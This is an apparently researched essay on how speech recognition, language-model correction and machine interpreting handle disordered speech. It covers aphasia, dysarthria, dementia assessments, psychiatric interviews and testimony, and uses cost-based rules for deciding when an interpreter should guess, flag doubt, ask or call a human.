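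Whisper sometimes completed unfinished sentences itself. In a separate experiment in February 2024, the team altered 241 recordings in several ways, such as adding noise or cutting them off mid-sentence. Cutting them off led to significantly more invented text, typically one or two words that seemed to be a guess at what came next. In the main test, the team confirmed inventions in 56 Whisper transcripts, 53 of them from speakers with aphasia. Koenecke and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern. The team found no inventions in the output of the other five services, but reviewed only part of it by hand.

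### What the speakers wanted to see

A word error rate (WER) depends on which transcript is treated as correct, and with aphasia there are several candidates. One speaker in the study said "H- h- he he wanted to, they were um, ball" and then "they were having a ball". A verbatim transcript keeps all of it. Mei and colleagues first removed fillers such as "um", then word fragments, then repeated words, and finally repeated phrases, which left "He wanted to, they were having a ball."

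Counting fillers such as "um" changed which product looked best. Rev AI had the highest average word error rate (WER) of the six, 78%, when its output was compared with everything the speakers with aphasia uttered. It had the lowest, 20%, once the team removed fillers from both the reference transcripts and the services' output. Most of the services drop "um" automatically, so a strict transcript counts many of their deliberate omissions as errors. The paper also reports that Whisper and Amazon swapped places, but its text and tables are inconsistent about which was ahead after the fullest cleaning, and the gap was never more than about two percentage points.

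The team asked people with aphasia which version they preferred. Six members of a conversation group at Boston University answered, and all six chose the most heavily cleaned one. They largely agreed that it came closest to what they had meant to say.

The preference of all six people for the cleaned version is limited evidence of what people with aphasia prefer in general. If only 61% of all people with aphasia preferred it, a random group of six would still all prefer it about one time in twenty. These six were also not a random group. They could all complete an online survey, most often used speech recognition, and all belonged to a group that discusses technology. Some participants thought that preferences might change during recovery, and those still in therapy saw some use in a rougher transcript as a record of progress. Participants wanted to choose the version themselves. Clinicians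 may need the verbatim version for other reasons.

The six were also judging very light editing. The cleaned sentence contains only words the speaker said, and it still begins with the abandoned "He wanted to" because nobody knew how that would have ended. Their answer supports removing stumbles from everyday messages, but not using software to guess the missing words.

Even deleting repeated words needs care when they contain the answer. If a patient corrects herself by saying "Tuesday, no, Thursday", a program that deletes "Tuesday, no" as a false start happens to get the day right. If she says "Thursday, no, Tuesday, no, Thursday", she may have corrected herself twice or she may not know the day, and a cleaned-up interpretation that says only "Thursday" hides that she might be unsure.

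### Letting a language model correct the transcript

Tests on impaired speech show that a language model that tidies transcripts can overcorrect badly. Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1, an open language model, on 130,000 pairs of faulty and correct transcripts, all from speakers with Parkinson's disease (*Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition*). They tested it on 633 TORGO phrases from speakers with mild to moderate dysarthria.

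Without correction, the recogniser had a WER of 10.83%. When the language model corrected every transcript, the WER nearly doubled to 20.01%. In another version, the team put the recogniser's confidence score next to each word and trained the model to focus on words with low scores, which gave a WER of 10.58%.

Correction without confidence scores can introduce errors. In one example, a speaker read "cub bear teased his papa", and the recogniser got every word right, giving "teased" a confidence score of 0.99. The plain correction model, which did not receive the score, changed "teased" to "asked". Hernandez and colleagues suggest this happened because forms of "ask" appeared 424 times in the training data and forms of "tease" only seven times. The model that received the score left the word alone.

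The confidence scores helped mainly by preventing harmful corrections. They nearly halved the error rate compared with plain correction, the comparison the paper's abstract stresses, but lowered it by only a quarter of a percentage point compared with leaving the transcript alone. Other ways of calculating the scores made the result worse than no correction. With transcripts from a version of Whisper, the word error rate ranged from 8.51% to 15.40%, against 8.64% uncorrected. Among the TORGO phrases on which the recogniser was less sure than average, the model improved 9.6% and made 5.1% worse.

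The scores also don't reliably identify errors. In Hernandez and colleagues' second example, the speaker said "what apple trading at" and the recogniser wrote "trained" for "trading". The wrong word had a score of 0.96, while the correct word "apple" had 0.93. The model did correct "trained", presumably because the sentence made little sense with it. A sentence that is missing a "not" usually still makes sense, so the model would seldom have that clue.

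Correction worked far better on material that many participants in the Speech Accessibility Project had read aloud, cutting the word error rate from 15.64% to 4.95%. On spontaneous speech and each participant's own commands, the rate fell only from 9.94% to about 9.5%. The model had probably seen much of the shared material during training, and repeated sentences inflate recognisers' scores in the same way.

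Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, gave the language model more input. Their program receives the recogniser's five best transcripts, keeps the parts on which they agree, and rewrites or merges the rest. It is instructed not to invent anything, especially names and numbers. After training on dysarthric speech, the best version cut the WER from 13.63% to 11.78%, while an untrained version did not lower it. On sentences that the recogniser had transcribed perfectly, the trained version introduced errors in only 0.32% of words, much less harm than the plain correction did in the other study.

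The team's main aim was to recover the speaker's meaning. On the 1,567 sentences where the top transcript contained errors, they automatically measured whether the edited version meant the same as the correct transcript. One measure, which scores whether either sentence implies the other, rose from 56 to about 63 out of 100. Another program extracted the general purpose and details of each request, and the edited transcripts scored about 85 for purpose and 60 for details.

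A bedside interpreter most needs the details. It is fairly easy to tell that a patient is talking about her pills, but the nurse needs to know which ones and since when. Nobody asked the speakers whether the edited sentences said what they meant, and Zheng and colleagues call for human evaluation.

The five transcripts could be more useful unedited. If three contain "not" and two don't, the program could ask the patient about that word or flag it to the nurse.

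### Turning a few words into a sentence

In some communication aids, such as the Revoice choker, the user types or mouths a few words and a language model writes the full sentence.

People who type by eye movement may need a second or more for each letter, which can make it hard to keep up with a conversation. In 2024, Shanqing Cai and colleagues at Google described a system that lets users type little more than the first letters of the words in a phrase and then pick the intended phrase from a list. Two people with ALS entered text 29% to 60% faster with it than with a conventional method.

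Two people is a very small sample, but the design has a good safeguard. The user sees the software's proposed sentences before anyone hears them, chooses whether to say one, and can spell out more of the words if no sentence fits.

In 2023, Stephanie Valencia and colleagues had 12 people who rely on communication aids try a language model that extended short replies, answered questions about their lives and phrased requests for help. The participants thought it could save them time and physical and mental effort. They also felt strongly that the phrases should reflect their own style and preferences. A person who is always brief may not want to sound formal and polite, and her friends might notice that the words are not hers.

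Condado dislikes giving up his own voice, even to a program that repeats exactly what he said. He would presumably object more if the program spoke a sentence he had only partly composed.

This safeguard fails for some of the people who could gain most from such aids. The speaker has to read a list of sentences and choose the right one, but aphasia often impairs reading as well as speech. A man with global aphasia might touch the first sentence every time, and the nurse would then hear a complete, courteous sentence that he appeared to have approved.

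Expanding his words can also change how others judge him. If the interpreter turns "pain... leg... no" into "The pain in my leg has gone", the nurse may skip the medication, whereas the three words alone would have made her ask what he meant. He could equally have meant that the leg doesn't hurt but something else does, or that he doesn't want her to touch it.

### Facilitated communication

Fluent sentences have misled people about disabled speakers even without software. Around 1990, a method called facilitated communication spread through schools and care homes in the United States. A facilitator steadied the hand or arm of a person who spoke little or not at all while that person typed. Many of these people had autism or severe intellectual disabilities, and some appeared to write long, articulate messages. Families believed they were hearing from a son or daughter for the first time.

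Researchers then checked who was writing. In a 1993 study, Douglas Wheeler and colleagues showed pictures to 12 people with autism and their facilitators and asked the 12 to type what they saw. Each pair sometimes saw the same picture and sometimes, without knowing it, different ones. Nobody typed the correct name of a picture that only the disabled person had seen. When the pictures differed, the typed answers matched the facilitator's picture. Other controlled tests gave the same result, and professional bodies rejected the method.

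Most facilitators were sincere. They did not realise that they were guiding the other person's hand and presenting what they themselves knew or expected as that person's words. Some of the messages accused parents of sexual abuse, and investigators acted on them before anyone tested who was producing the words.

The comparison between facilitated communication and speech software has limits. Condado writes his own sentences, and a recogniser that mishears one word in eight still bases its output on what he said. Users of the abbreviation system choose their own phrases. An aid resembles facilitated communication only if the person contributes very little, cannot check the result, and has listeners who very much want the message to be real. All three conditions could hold for a patient with severe aphasia whose device is given the time of day, her diagnosis and patients' usual requests.

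The facilitators' confidence and the quality of the prose were useless as evidence of who was writing. The typed messages often suited the situation because the facilitator knew the situation. A device that uses the clock and the patient's heart rate can likewise produce a sentence that fits the moment, whether or not the patient meant it. The picture test worked because it depended on something that only the disabled person knew. For the woman on the ward, that would be whether she has swallowed a pill since Sunday, which the device can't work out from context.

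## When should the speaker's exact words be kept, errors included?

Cleaning up speech removes evidence when the listener is assessing the speaker. A doctor testing someone's memory listens for stumbles, a psychiatrist may learn as much from how a patient talks as from what he says, and a judge may have to decide how sure a witness is. The people with aphasia who preferred a cleaned transcript were thinking of everyday messages, where the reader learns nothing from a stumble.

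### Memory tests

Dementia often makes it hard to find words, so an interpreter who supplies the missing word hides the symptom. Torkpoor, Fioretos and colleagues (2022), in *I Know Hyena. Do you Know Hyena?*, recorded 19 interpreted dementia assessments at a memory clinic in southern Sweden. Some interpreters supplied the word a patient was looking for, left out repetitions, or corrected a patient whose answer seemed unsuitable. The clinic had asked for authorised healthcare interpreters each time, but only two of the interpreters had any authorisation, and most had no formal training.

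The interpreters' own difficulties could also look like the patient's. One patient, asked to name as many animals as possible in a minute, listed nine in Arabic without much trouble, but the interpreter did not know all the Swedish names. He seems to have turned a buffalo into an "eyenoceros" and then a hippopotamus, and when he described a turtle as an animal without legs, the clinician suggested a snake. Invented words can be a sign of language impairment, and the clinician could not tell whether "eyenoceros" came from the patient or the interpreter.

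In another assessment, the clinician asked what day of the week it was, and the interpreter asked the patient in Somali which week it was. The patient asked what that meant. The clinician thought the patient had not understood and listed the days, a hint that the test forbids and that could lower his score. Afterwards the clinician said the interpreting had felt good because the interpreter spoke fluent Swedish. Later in the same assessment, the patient asked the interpreter, "I know hyena. Do you know hyena?" The patient did not return for further tests.

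An interpreter can affect the test results of healthy people too. The review *Linguistic Barriers in U.S. Neuropsychological Assessment* describes an experiment in Puerto Rico in which research assistants tested volunteers without neurological problems, with and without an interpreter. The interpreter significantly changed scores on verbal tests and generally made scores more variable. Nobody knows whether the effect would be the same size in patients.

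Training may help, but the evidence is weak. *Interpreter Communication Quality in Cognitive Assessments for Dementia* describes a randomised trial with 126 participants in which an online course did not significantly improve interpreters' communication overall. Communication improved significantly only among those who finished at least 70% of the course, and they may have been more conscientious to begin with.

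For *Clinician‐interpreter collaboration in multilingual dementia assessments*, Cavuoto, Clarke and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 clinicians and 24 interpreters in Australia. The clinicians were glad when interpreters told them that a patient had trouble finding or pronouncing words. They were uneasy when an interpreter gave the patient extra prompts or talked with the patient for much longer than the question required.

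Researchers who build software to detect dementia already avoid tools that tidy speech. For *Forgotten Words* (2026), people translated 2,000 English transcripts into Filipino by hand, with instructions to keep the repetitions and false starts. The researchers avoided machine translation because it makes halting speech fluent, which would erase the signs their software had to learn. For similar reasons, *Linguistic and Audio Embedding-Based Machine Learning for Alzheimer's Dementia* (2025) used a speech recogniser that keeps "um" and "uh".

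### Psychiatric interviews

Marcos (1979), *Effects of interpreters on the evaluation of psychopathology in non-English-speaking patients*, is the classic account of interpreters tidying disordered speech. It draws on eight taped interviews and on discussions with psychiatrists and untrained hospital interpreters, and concludes that interpreters' distortions could lead a psychiatrist to misjudge a patient's mental state.

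*Working through interpreters* (Farooq and Fear, 2003) reprints an example in which a psychiatrist asked a patient whether anything bothered him. He answered that God was with him, that "they can't get me", and that he felt protected by his new trousers. The interpreter reported that he was not afraid, felt good and no longer had headaches. The patient had also said these things, but the interpreter left out everything that would have worried a psychiatrist.

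An interpreter who tries to make sense of a patient's words can also change one symptom into another. In a second example, a patient spoke in fragments about India, Handsworth, prime ministers and a Rajah. The interpreter reported that the patient believed he was involved with India's prime minister in preventing a war. This turned disconnected speech into a grandiose delusion, which might point to a different diagnosis.

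More recent accounts are similar. For *Ad hoc interpreters in South African psychiatric services* (2020), Hagan, Hunt and colleagues interviewed seven psychiatrists at one hospital, where staff and others often interpret without training. One said that interpreters try to "clean up the content" without realising that they are censoring signs of illness. Another described a patient saying three hundred words and the interpreter relaying them as "Yes, he says it's true". In another South African study, security guards who interpret for psychiatric patients said that they tend to make sense of what patients say.

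These studies are small, and none measured how often tidying the patient's words led to a wrong diagnosis. The problem may also be avoidable. Farooq and Fear report from their own earlier research that psychiatrists can diagnose reliably when a qualified, experienced interpreter meets them before and after the interview.

Psychiatrists also learn from what transcripts leave out. According to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), pauses alone helped predict formal thought disorder, a disorganisation of thinking that shows in speech, in three sets of recordings. In England, INforMHAA's guidance, *Best practices for Approved Mental Health Professionals and Interpreters working together* (2024), explains that professionals assessing someone under the Mental Health Act gauge the person's mental state partly from how they communicate.

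Translation software tends to tidy speech. Züfle, Teleki and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation*, had people check how four systems translated 80 halting stretches of English telephone conversation into eight languages. The checkers marked 1,098 places where a system had dropped a hesitation, false start or self-correction, and 446 where it had added one or changed its type. False starts and self-corrections harmed translation quality most, while "um" and "you know" did almost no harm. This is a problem because speakers use self-corrections to change what they claim.

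### Testimony

Paragraph 9 of the CEPEJ guidelines explains why court interpreters feel pressure to tidy up what speakers say. Listeners tend to judge interpreting by whether it sounds fluent and well phrased, so an interpreter who faithfully reproduces a halting answer may sound incompetent. The paragraph therefore recommends that courts make it possible for interpreters to preserve pauses, hesitations and false starts, which it calls evidentiary features, without pressure to "smooth out" the content.

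Suppose a witness is asked whether the car was blue and answers, "It was... blue, I think, yes, blue." If the interpreter says "It was blue", the witness sounds certain to the court. The other side's lawyer has no reason to ask how good the light was, and if a second witness says green, the judge will compare two statements that sound equally firm.

A reasonable objection to keeping hesitations is that people read too much into them. In experiments in the 1970s, Bonnie Erickson, William O'Barr and colleagues presented the same testimony in a direct style and in one full of hedges and hesitations, and people found the direct witness more believable. Yet a 2003 review by Bella DePaulo and colleagues found that pauses and "ums" were hardly more common in lies than in truthful statements. An interpreter who accurately reproduces a frightened, honest witness's hesitations may therefore make that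 witness less believable.

CEPEJ asks judges to interpret hesitations with more care, noting in paragraph 67 that a vulnerable person's pauses, silences or apparent inconsistencies may come from stress rather than evasion. Preserving them still seems right, since witnesses who speak the court's own language run the same risk of seeming evasive, and an interpreter who removed the hesitations would be deciding how credible the witness should sound. But this depends on the judge knowing whether a pause came from the witness or the machine, since a pause in the machine's output may only mean that the software was slow.

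Cleaning a transcript also changes how people judge a speaker's feelings. Züfle and colleagues asked 18 people to rate the emotions in the same conversations, presented as audio, a full transcript or a cleaned transcript. On a scale from 0 to 5, removing the disfluencies raised perceived sadness by 0.29 and fear by 0.21. These shifts are small, and a second method of sorting the answers found more negative emotions in the full transcript than in the cleaned one. It may matter more that people agreed more often about the speaker's general mood when they read the cleaned version (67% against 61%), which left them less room for doubt although the speaker had been no clearer.

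### Hesitant consent and refusal

A surgeon asks an old woman through an interpreter whether she agrees to an operation, and she answers in German, "Na ja, wenn's sein muss", roughly "Well, if it has to be". She may be resigned but willing, she may think she has no choice, or she may be saying what her daughter wants to hear. If the interpreter says "yes", the surgeon will hand her the form, whereas "I suppose so, if it has to be" gives the surgeon a reason to ask what is worrying her. Consent is valid only if the patient gives it freely, so the interpreter should convey her reluctance.

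Marcos recorded a similar case with more at stake. A psychiatrist asked a woman whether she sometimes felt that life was not worth living, but the interpreter asked her whether she was sad or liked her life. "No. Yes," she answered, adding that her children needed her, that she could not give up, and that she preferred not to think about it. The interpreter reported only that she loved her children and that they needed her, so the psychiatrist got no answer to the question about suicide.

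The meaning of a short answer also depends on the exact wording of the question. In the Swedish recordings, a clinician asked a patient, "Have you lost interest in your looks?" The interpreter turned this into a statement, "You no longer care about your looks", and the patient said "No". That would have been a clear answer to the original question, but after a negative statement it could mean that the patient agreed or disagreed. The interpreter passed on only the "No", and the clinician had no reason to doubt it.

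Some refusals consist almost entirely of hesitation. In Japanese, an ordinary way to decline is to say "Sore wa chotto..." ("That is a little...") and leave the sentence unfinished. If a patient says this to a nurse, software that removes fillers and unfinished phrases could delete the whole refusal, and a word-for-word translation would confuse the nurse. "I'd rather not..." is closer to what the patient said.

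### When exact words mislead

Restarts can make a competent person sound confused in translation, much as the gloss "We go hospital" did. Listeners hardly notice restarts in their own language, but in a translation they hear them in someone else's voice and often in an odd place. Züfle and colleagues found that when people translated expressions such as "you know", the expression kept the same grammatical surroundings less than 8% of the time in every language they studied. It is still unclear whether a translated hesitation gives the new listener the same impression as the original.

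Torkpoor and colleagues' paper contains an accidental example of a misleading literal translation. Besides "eyenoceros", the interpreter's list of animals includes a "crawlanimal", which is a literal translation of "krypdjur", the normal Swedish word for a reptile. In English it looks like a second invented word, so a reader who knows no Swedish will think worse of the interpreter than he deserves. An English-speaking doctor who received a patient's words translated this way could make the same mistake about the patient.

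Psychiatrists can also mistake trouble with a language for illness. In *The Effect of Interview Language on the Evaluation of Psychopathology* (1973), ten Spanish-speaking patients with schizophrenia seemed more ill when interviewed in English than in Spanish. Different psychiatrists rated the two sets of interviews, so differences between the raters may explain part of the gap. Farooq and Fear cite this study but wrongly report that the patients seemed more ill in Spanish.

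In everyday talk, most speakers want their message to get through. In *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs*, Toyin, Apampa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 40 adults who stutter and 30 speech therapists. The adults who stutter favoured transcripts of what they intended to say, to help them communicate, while the therapists preferred transcripts of the sounds produced, for assessment and documentation. These preferences are compatible because the transcripts serve different purposes. A man ordering lunch needs only his intended words conveyed, but he might want a record of his stutter for his therapist that afternoon.

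### Slips that have no translation

An interpreter may be unable to preserve a speaker's error in translation. Under the guidelines in *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (2026), written with people who stutter, transcribers write the intended word if the speaker merely mispronounces it, but keep what she said if it is a different word, such as "royal place" for "royal palace". This works in a transcript because the reader can see how alike "place" and "palace" are. The words lose that likeness in translation, so a small slip of the tongue becomes a strange remark.

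*Mental Health Interpreting Guidelines for Interpreters* (Hlavac, 2017) advises human interpreters who cannot reproduce a feature of speech, such as a stutter or a rhyme, to describe it to the clinician and make clear that the description is their own. The guidelines, which two Australian interpreters' associations endorse, also warn interpreters not to "make meaning" out of odd speech or help a patient with test answers.

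In this invented example, a doctor at a memory clinic asks an 80-year-old German-speaking man about his morning. The described rendering is the verbatim one plus the comments in the last column, which the interpreter makes in its own name.

| What he says | Verbatim rendering | Cleaned rendering | Comment in the described rendering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heute früh hab ich, hab ich Kaffee gemacht. | This morning I, I made coffee. | This morning I made coffee. | (none) |
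| Dann hab ich die Tabletten in die Schlüssel getan. | Then I put the pills in the keys. | Then I put the pills in the bowl. | I heard the word for "keys". The word for "bowl" is almost the same. |
| Meine Frau hat gesagt, ich soll... ach, die ist ja tot. | My wife said I should... oh, she's dead, of course. | My wife told me to. | He paused for about five seconds before "oh". |
| Dann hab ich auf das Dings geguckt, das mit der Zeit. | Then I looked at the thingy, the one with the time. | Then I looked at the clock. | He did not use a word for "clock" or "watch". |

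Everybody restarts sentences the way he does in the first line, and the cleaned-up translation loses almost nothing. If the doctor wants to know how often he does it, she will learn more from a recording than from an interpreter's imitation.

In the second line, "Schlüssel" (keys) and "Schüssel" (bowl) differ by a single sound, so a German doctor would probably hear a slip of the tongue. The verbatim English makes the patient sound as if he no longer knows what keys are for, and the cleaned English hides that he said the wrong word. Only the comment lets an English-speaking doctor consider that possibility, and she still has to ask him where he put the pills.

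Cleaning does real damage only in the third line. He interrupts himself, so software would probably drop the end of the sentence as a stray remark and keep the part that sounds complete. The doctor would then think he has a wife at home who looks after his pills, and might send him home because of that. The mistake would matter just as much if he were talking to a neighbour.

The cleaned rendering in the last line supplies the word he could not find, as some of the Swedish interpreters did. This requires choosing between a clock and a watch, though he never specified which. Supplying "the clock" would be kind at a dinner table, but in a memory test it would produce a wrong result.

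A machine interpreter has a further problem with the second line, because the slip may be its own. If the man said "Schüssel" and the software misheard it, a verbatim rendering would attribute the software's error to him while the doctor is testing his language. *Reading Between the Lines* warns that recognition errors can distort transcripts of patients' speech in this kind of assessment. The software may also correct a real slip before the doctor learns of it. The comment in the table therefore begins with "I heard", because the software can report only what it recognized, which may differ from what he said.

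An interpreter's comments take time, and a doctor who hears one after every sentence will stop listening. Human interpreters can save some for a talk with the clinician afterwards, but clinicians and interpreters told Cavuoto and colleagues that time pressure often prevents these talks. An AI interpreter could show its comments on the doctor's screen.

### A cleaned rendering with a verbatim record

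An interpreting system could produce a cleaned rendering for the conversation and a verbatim transcript, stored with the original audio, for anyone who needs to check. According to *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025), many recognition services already let the user keep or drop disfluencies, though imperfectly. *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (2026) presents a way to get verbatim text with word timings from a recogniser on demand. Most research has instead favoured cleaned transcripts. *What Counts as an Error?* (2026) found only one recent paper that tested recognisers on both kinds of transcript, and warns that a system may look best for people who stutter because it removes the stutter without indicating it.

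Verbatim translation is harder to get than verbatim transcription. When Züfle and colleagues told systems to preserve disfluencies, Google's Gemini came closer to the human translations in every language, while Llama, an open model, scored up to 17 points out of 100 lower in some languages. Giving a model two sample translations helped more reliably, but only by a few points.

The audio is the most valuable part of the record, because even a verbatim transcript is the software's version of what the person said. CEPEJ recommends that recordings made for quality review capture both the original speech and the interpretation. Its example is a dispute over parental responsibility, in which an appeal court could check whether the interpreter had conveyed a parent's hesitation or emotion. Farooq and Fear (2003) similarly advised psychiatrists who suspect thought disorder and cannot get a verbatim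 translation to tape the interview, so that the interpreter or a colleague who speaks the language can review it.

A record does not help a listener who acts before anyone checks it, such as a nurse on a medication round, so the cleaned rendering has to be safe by itself. It can drop fillers and broken-off syllables, but it should keep hedges, negatives, self-corrections, contradictions and unfinished answers, and it should never supply a missing word. This is a much lighter edit than current software tends to make, and it would keep both the man's third sentence and "if it has to be".

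Recording also has drawbacks. The Spanish-speaking patients who feared that their details would reach the immigration authorities might say less if they were recorded, and a person with dementia may not understand what she is agreeing to. If a patient refuses to be recorded, only the verbatim transcript remains, and nobody can check it against her voice.

Whether the interpreter keeps the speaker's exact words or edits them should depend on the purpose of the conversation. In everyday talk, the speaker should choose, since the words are theirs. In a memory test or psychiatric assessment, the clinician should set the interpreter to verbatim and tell the patient beforehand. The patient may refuse the test, but if he takes it, the software shouldn't improve his answers without the clinician knowing. In court, the interpreter should follow the rules of evidence. If nobody has chosen, a light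 edit is a reasonable default, with a notice on the listener's screen that the words have been edited.

The relative holding the phone should have no say in whether the interpreter keeps the speaker's errors. A son who wants his mother home by the weekend may prefer a version in which she sounds well, and a son who wants control of her money may prefer one in which she sounds confused.

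## When should the interpreter ask, flag its doubt or refuse to guess?

An interpreter that is unsure what a speaker said should choose the response with the lowest expected harm, counting both possible mistakes and the trouble that the response itself causes. Guessing causes no immediate trouble but can lead to a wrong dose. A question takes effort from a tired patient, a flag interrupts the nurse, and a qualified human may take half an hour to arrive.

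### Comparing the costs

Let p be the probability that the interpreter's best reading is right, and let L be the harm if that reading is wrong and nobody notices. The responses then have these expected costs:

- Guess: (1 − p) × L.
- Flag: f + (1 − p) × L′, where f is the cost of interrupting the listener and L′ is the harm of a mistake when she knows about the doubt.
- Hand over: D, the cost of bringing in a qualified human, including the wait.
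- Ask: c + (1 − r) × B, where c is the cost of the question, r is the chance that the answer settles the doubt, and B is the cost of the best other response if it doesn't.

Suppose the app gives an 80% probability to its best reading of the woman's answer about her blood thinner. On an invented scale where higher is worse, an unnoticed mistake scores 100. A mistake after the app flags its doubt scores 30, because the nurse would probably look in the pill box before acting. Asking a question adds 2 points and settles the doubt half the time, a flag adds 1 and a handover adds 15.

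| Situation | Guess | Flag | Hand over | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood thinner, p = 0.8 | 20 | 7 | 15 | 5.5 (then flag) |
| Small talk, p = 0.8, L = 5, L′ = 4 | 1 | 1.8 | 15 | 2.5 (then guess) |
| Blood thinner, p = 0.4 | 60 | 19 | 15 | 9.5 (then hand over) |
| Blood thinner, p = 0.4, after a failed question (r = 0.1) | 60 | 19 | 15 | 15.5 (then hand over) |

If the unclear speech is about the blood thinner, the interpreter should ask, and flag its doubt if the answer doesn't help. If it is a remark about the weather, the interpreter should guess. When several readings are possible and the best has only a 40% chance of being right, it should ask once. If that fails and a second question has only a 10% chance of success, it should stop asking and call a human.

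Letting a machine decline to answer is an old idea in statistics. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for a pattern recogniser that may reject an unclear input. In the notation above, a system that can only guess or hand over should guess if p is greater than 1 − D/L, which is 85% for the blood thinner. It doesn't need to know p exactly, only whether it is above the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of an 80% threshold, where probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

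An interpreter that can also ask and flag has more than one threshold. With the invented costs for the blood thinner, they are:

| Probability of the best reading | Cheapest response |
|---|---|
| Above 98.6% | Render without comment |
| 90% to 98.6% | Render and flag |
| 53% to 90% | Ask, then flag if still unclear |
| Below 53% | Ask, then hand over if still unclear |

With the penalties set for small talk, guessing has the lowest expected penalty until the probability that the guess is right falls to 20%. An interpreter that used a single confidence cut-off for the whole conversation would therefore ask for clarification too often about the weather and too rarely about the pills.

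### How others apply the rule

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built the same comparison into language models that carry out tasks for a user. Before each question, the model estimates how much the possible answers would improve its final choice, and it asks only if the improvement exceeds the penalty for asking. They tested the method on guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, choosing flights and shopping online, with a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

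A question can also be informative without being useful. The assistant in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) therefore judges a question by how much the answer would improve its action, and the paper compares it with a version that only seeks as much information as possible. If the interpreter asked the woman which pharmacy she uses, it would learn something new, but the nurse would still not know whether she has taken the pills.

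Chatbots follow a looser version of the rule. *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's written guidance, under which an assistant should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. It should normally "take a stab at fulfilling the request" unless a mistake would be too serious or the request is too unclear. This default is sensible when the user can read the reply and complain, but the woman on the ward can't read it.

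People also consider how unsure they are and how serious a mistake would be, but not in the proportions the formula gives. For *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 120 people imagined following instructions such as fetching a pot from one of several closed cabinets. Any doubt about which cabinet was meant raised their rating for asking by about 20 points on a 100-point scale, whether there were two cabinets or three. The rating rose much less when a mistake would be more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. The scenes were imagined, but the results suggest that a machine that copied human habits would not give enough weight to the consequences of a mistake.

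### What the numbers leave out

These burdens fall on different people. The patient suffers from a wrong dose and has to answer the app's questions, the nurse has to deal with its flags, and the hospital pays for human interpreters. The nurse usually also judges whether the app is any good. A company that tuned its product to her complaints would overestimate the burden of interruptions and underestimate the harm from errors she never notices.

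The interpreter has to judge the stakes from words it may have misheard. If it interprets a dialect word meaning "dizzy" as "tired", it treats the sentence as small talk and guesses. It would do better to judge the stakes from the nurse's question, which is usually the clearest speech in the room. If she has asked about a blood thinner, the answer matters even if it sounds like small talk.

Two opposite mistakes can also do different amounts of harm. If the woman has stopped her pills and the nurse thinks she is taking them, she risks a clot. If she is taking them and the nurse thinks she has stopped, she may get an extra dose and bleed. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer. An interpreter could likewise require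 more certainty before choosing the reading that would be more dangerous if wrong. Separate thresholds would also help with badly calibrated scores, since scores that are too high for dialect speakers make the interpreter more likely to guess.

The chance that a question will help depends on the kind of doubt. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish ambiguity rejection, for inputs where the model cannot reliably choose between possible answers, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike anything in its training data. Most models trained only to choose between answers don't detect novelty, so the app needs a separate check for it. If the app hesitates between "taken" and "not taken", one question may settle it. If the woman's whole way of speaking is new to the app, the chance is close to zero from the start, and the app should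 call for a human before it tires her with questions.

Each question also uses attention that another question may need. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies software agents working on several tasks that share one person's limited attention, and notes that searching for missing information elsewhere saves that attention for other tasks. A frail patient may have the energy for only three or four clarifications in a visit. If the nurse can settle a question about pills by counting those left in the box, the interpreter can save its question for something only the patient knows, such as where it hurts. Dong and colleagues treat every question as an equal burden, but for a patient who is tiring, or ashamed that nobody understands her, the fourth is harder than the first.

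### Questions for people who agree too easily

The formula also assumes that an answer is reliable if it seems to settle the doubt. Suppose the interpreter asks, "Did you mean that you've been taking them since Sunday?" and the woman says yes to whatever it suggests. Its best reading is wrong one time in five, so the expected loss from asking is 2 + 0.2 × 100 = 22, which is higher than from guessing. The nurse would also be more confident in the wrong answer, because the patient seemed to confirm it.

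Even occasional false agreement can make asking first the worse choice. If one in ten of her answers that seem to settle the matter is false, the expected loss from asking first rises from 5.5 to 10.5. The interpreter should then just flag the doubt, which has an expected loss of 7. With these numbers, asking first is better only if fewer than 3% of those answers are false.

The wording of a question affects the answer. *Narrative Practice in Investigative Interviews of Individuals With Intellectual Disability* summarises research on police interviews, which found that open questions consistently bring longer and fuller answers. Yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions can reduce accuracy because people guess or answer without understanding. Suggestive questions such as "Did you mean...?", which imply an answer or introduce new information, are riskier still.

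A fully open question, such as "Tell me about your pills", invites a long answer, and the software handles long, slurred answers worst. People with mild to moderate dementia found concrete questions with clear response options easier than abstract ones, according to *Self-reporting quality of life in mild-to-moderate Alzheimer's disease and Lewy body dementia*. But they often chose whichever option they had heard last, and looked to the interviewer or carer for confirmation, asking "Is that right?"

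A transcript in *Attending to Methodological Challenges in Qualitative Research*, a paper on interviewing seriously ill people with communication impairments, shows how guessing at unclear speech or offering a choice of answers can leave a speaker's meaning in doubt. An interviewer asked a care home resident about fears for the future, and the recording has only an inaudible word followed by "don't". The interviewer replied, "You don't know", though the resident might have meant "I don't have any". The interviewer then asked whether the resident was more afraid of going to the hospital or of staying in the home, and the resident picked staying, the last option. That may well have been true, since the resident went on to say that the staff didn't listen to reports of feeling ill, but the answer alone couldn't show it.

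For the woman with the blood thinner, the interpreter could start with a specific question that doesn't suggest an answer, such as "When did you last take one of these pills?", while the nurse holds up the box. If the reply is unclear, it could give both readings equal weight by asking, "Have you taken them since Sunday, or not taken them?", and then ask again with the order reversed. The same answer both times is fairly good evidence. If she picks the last option both times, the interpreter still doesn't know whether she has taken the pills and should tell the nurse so.

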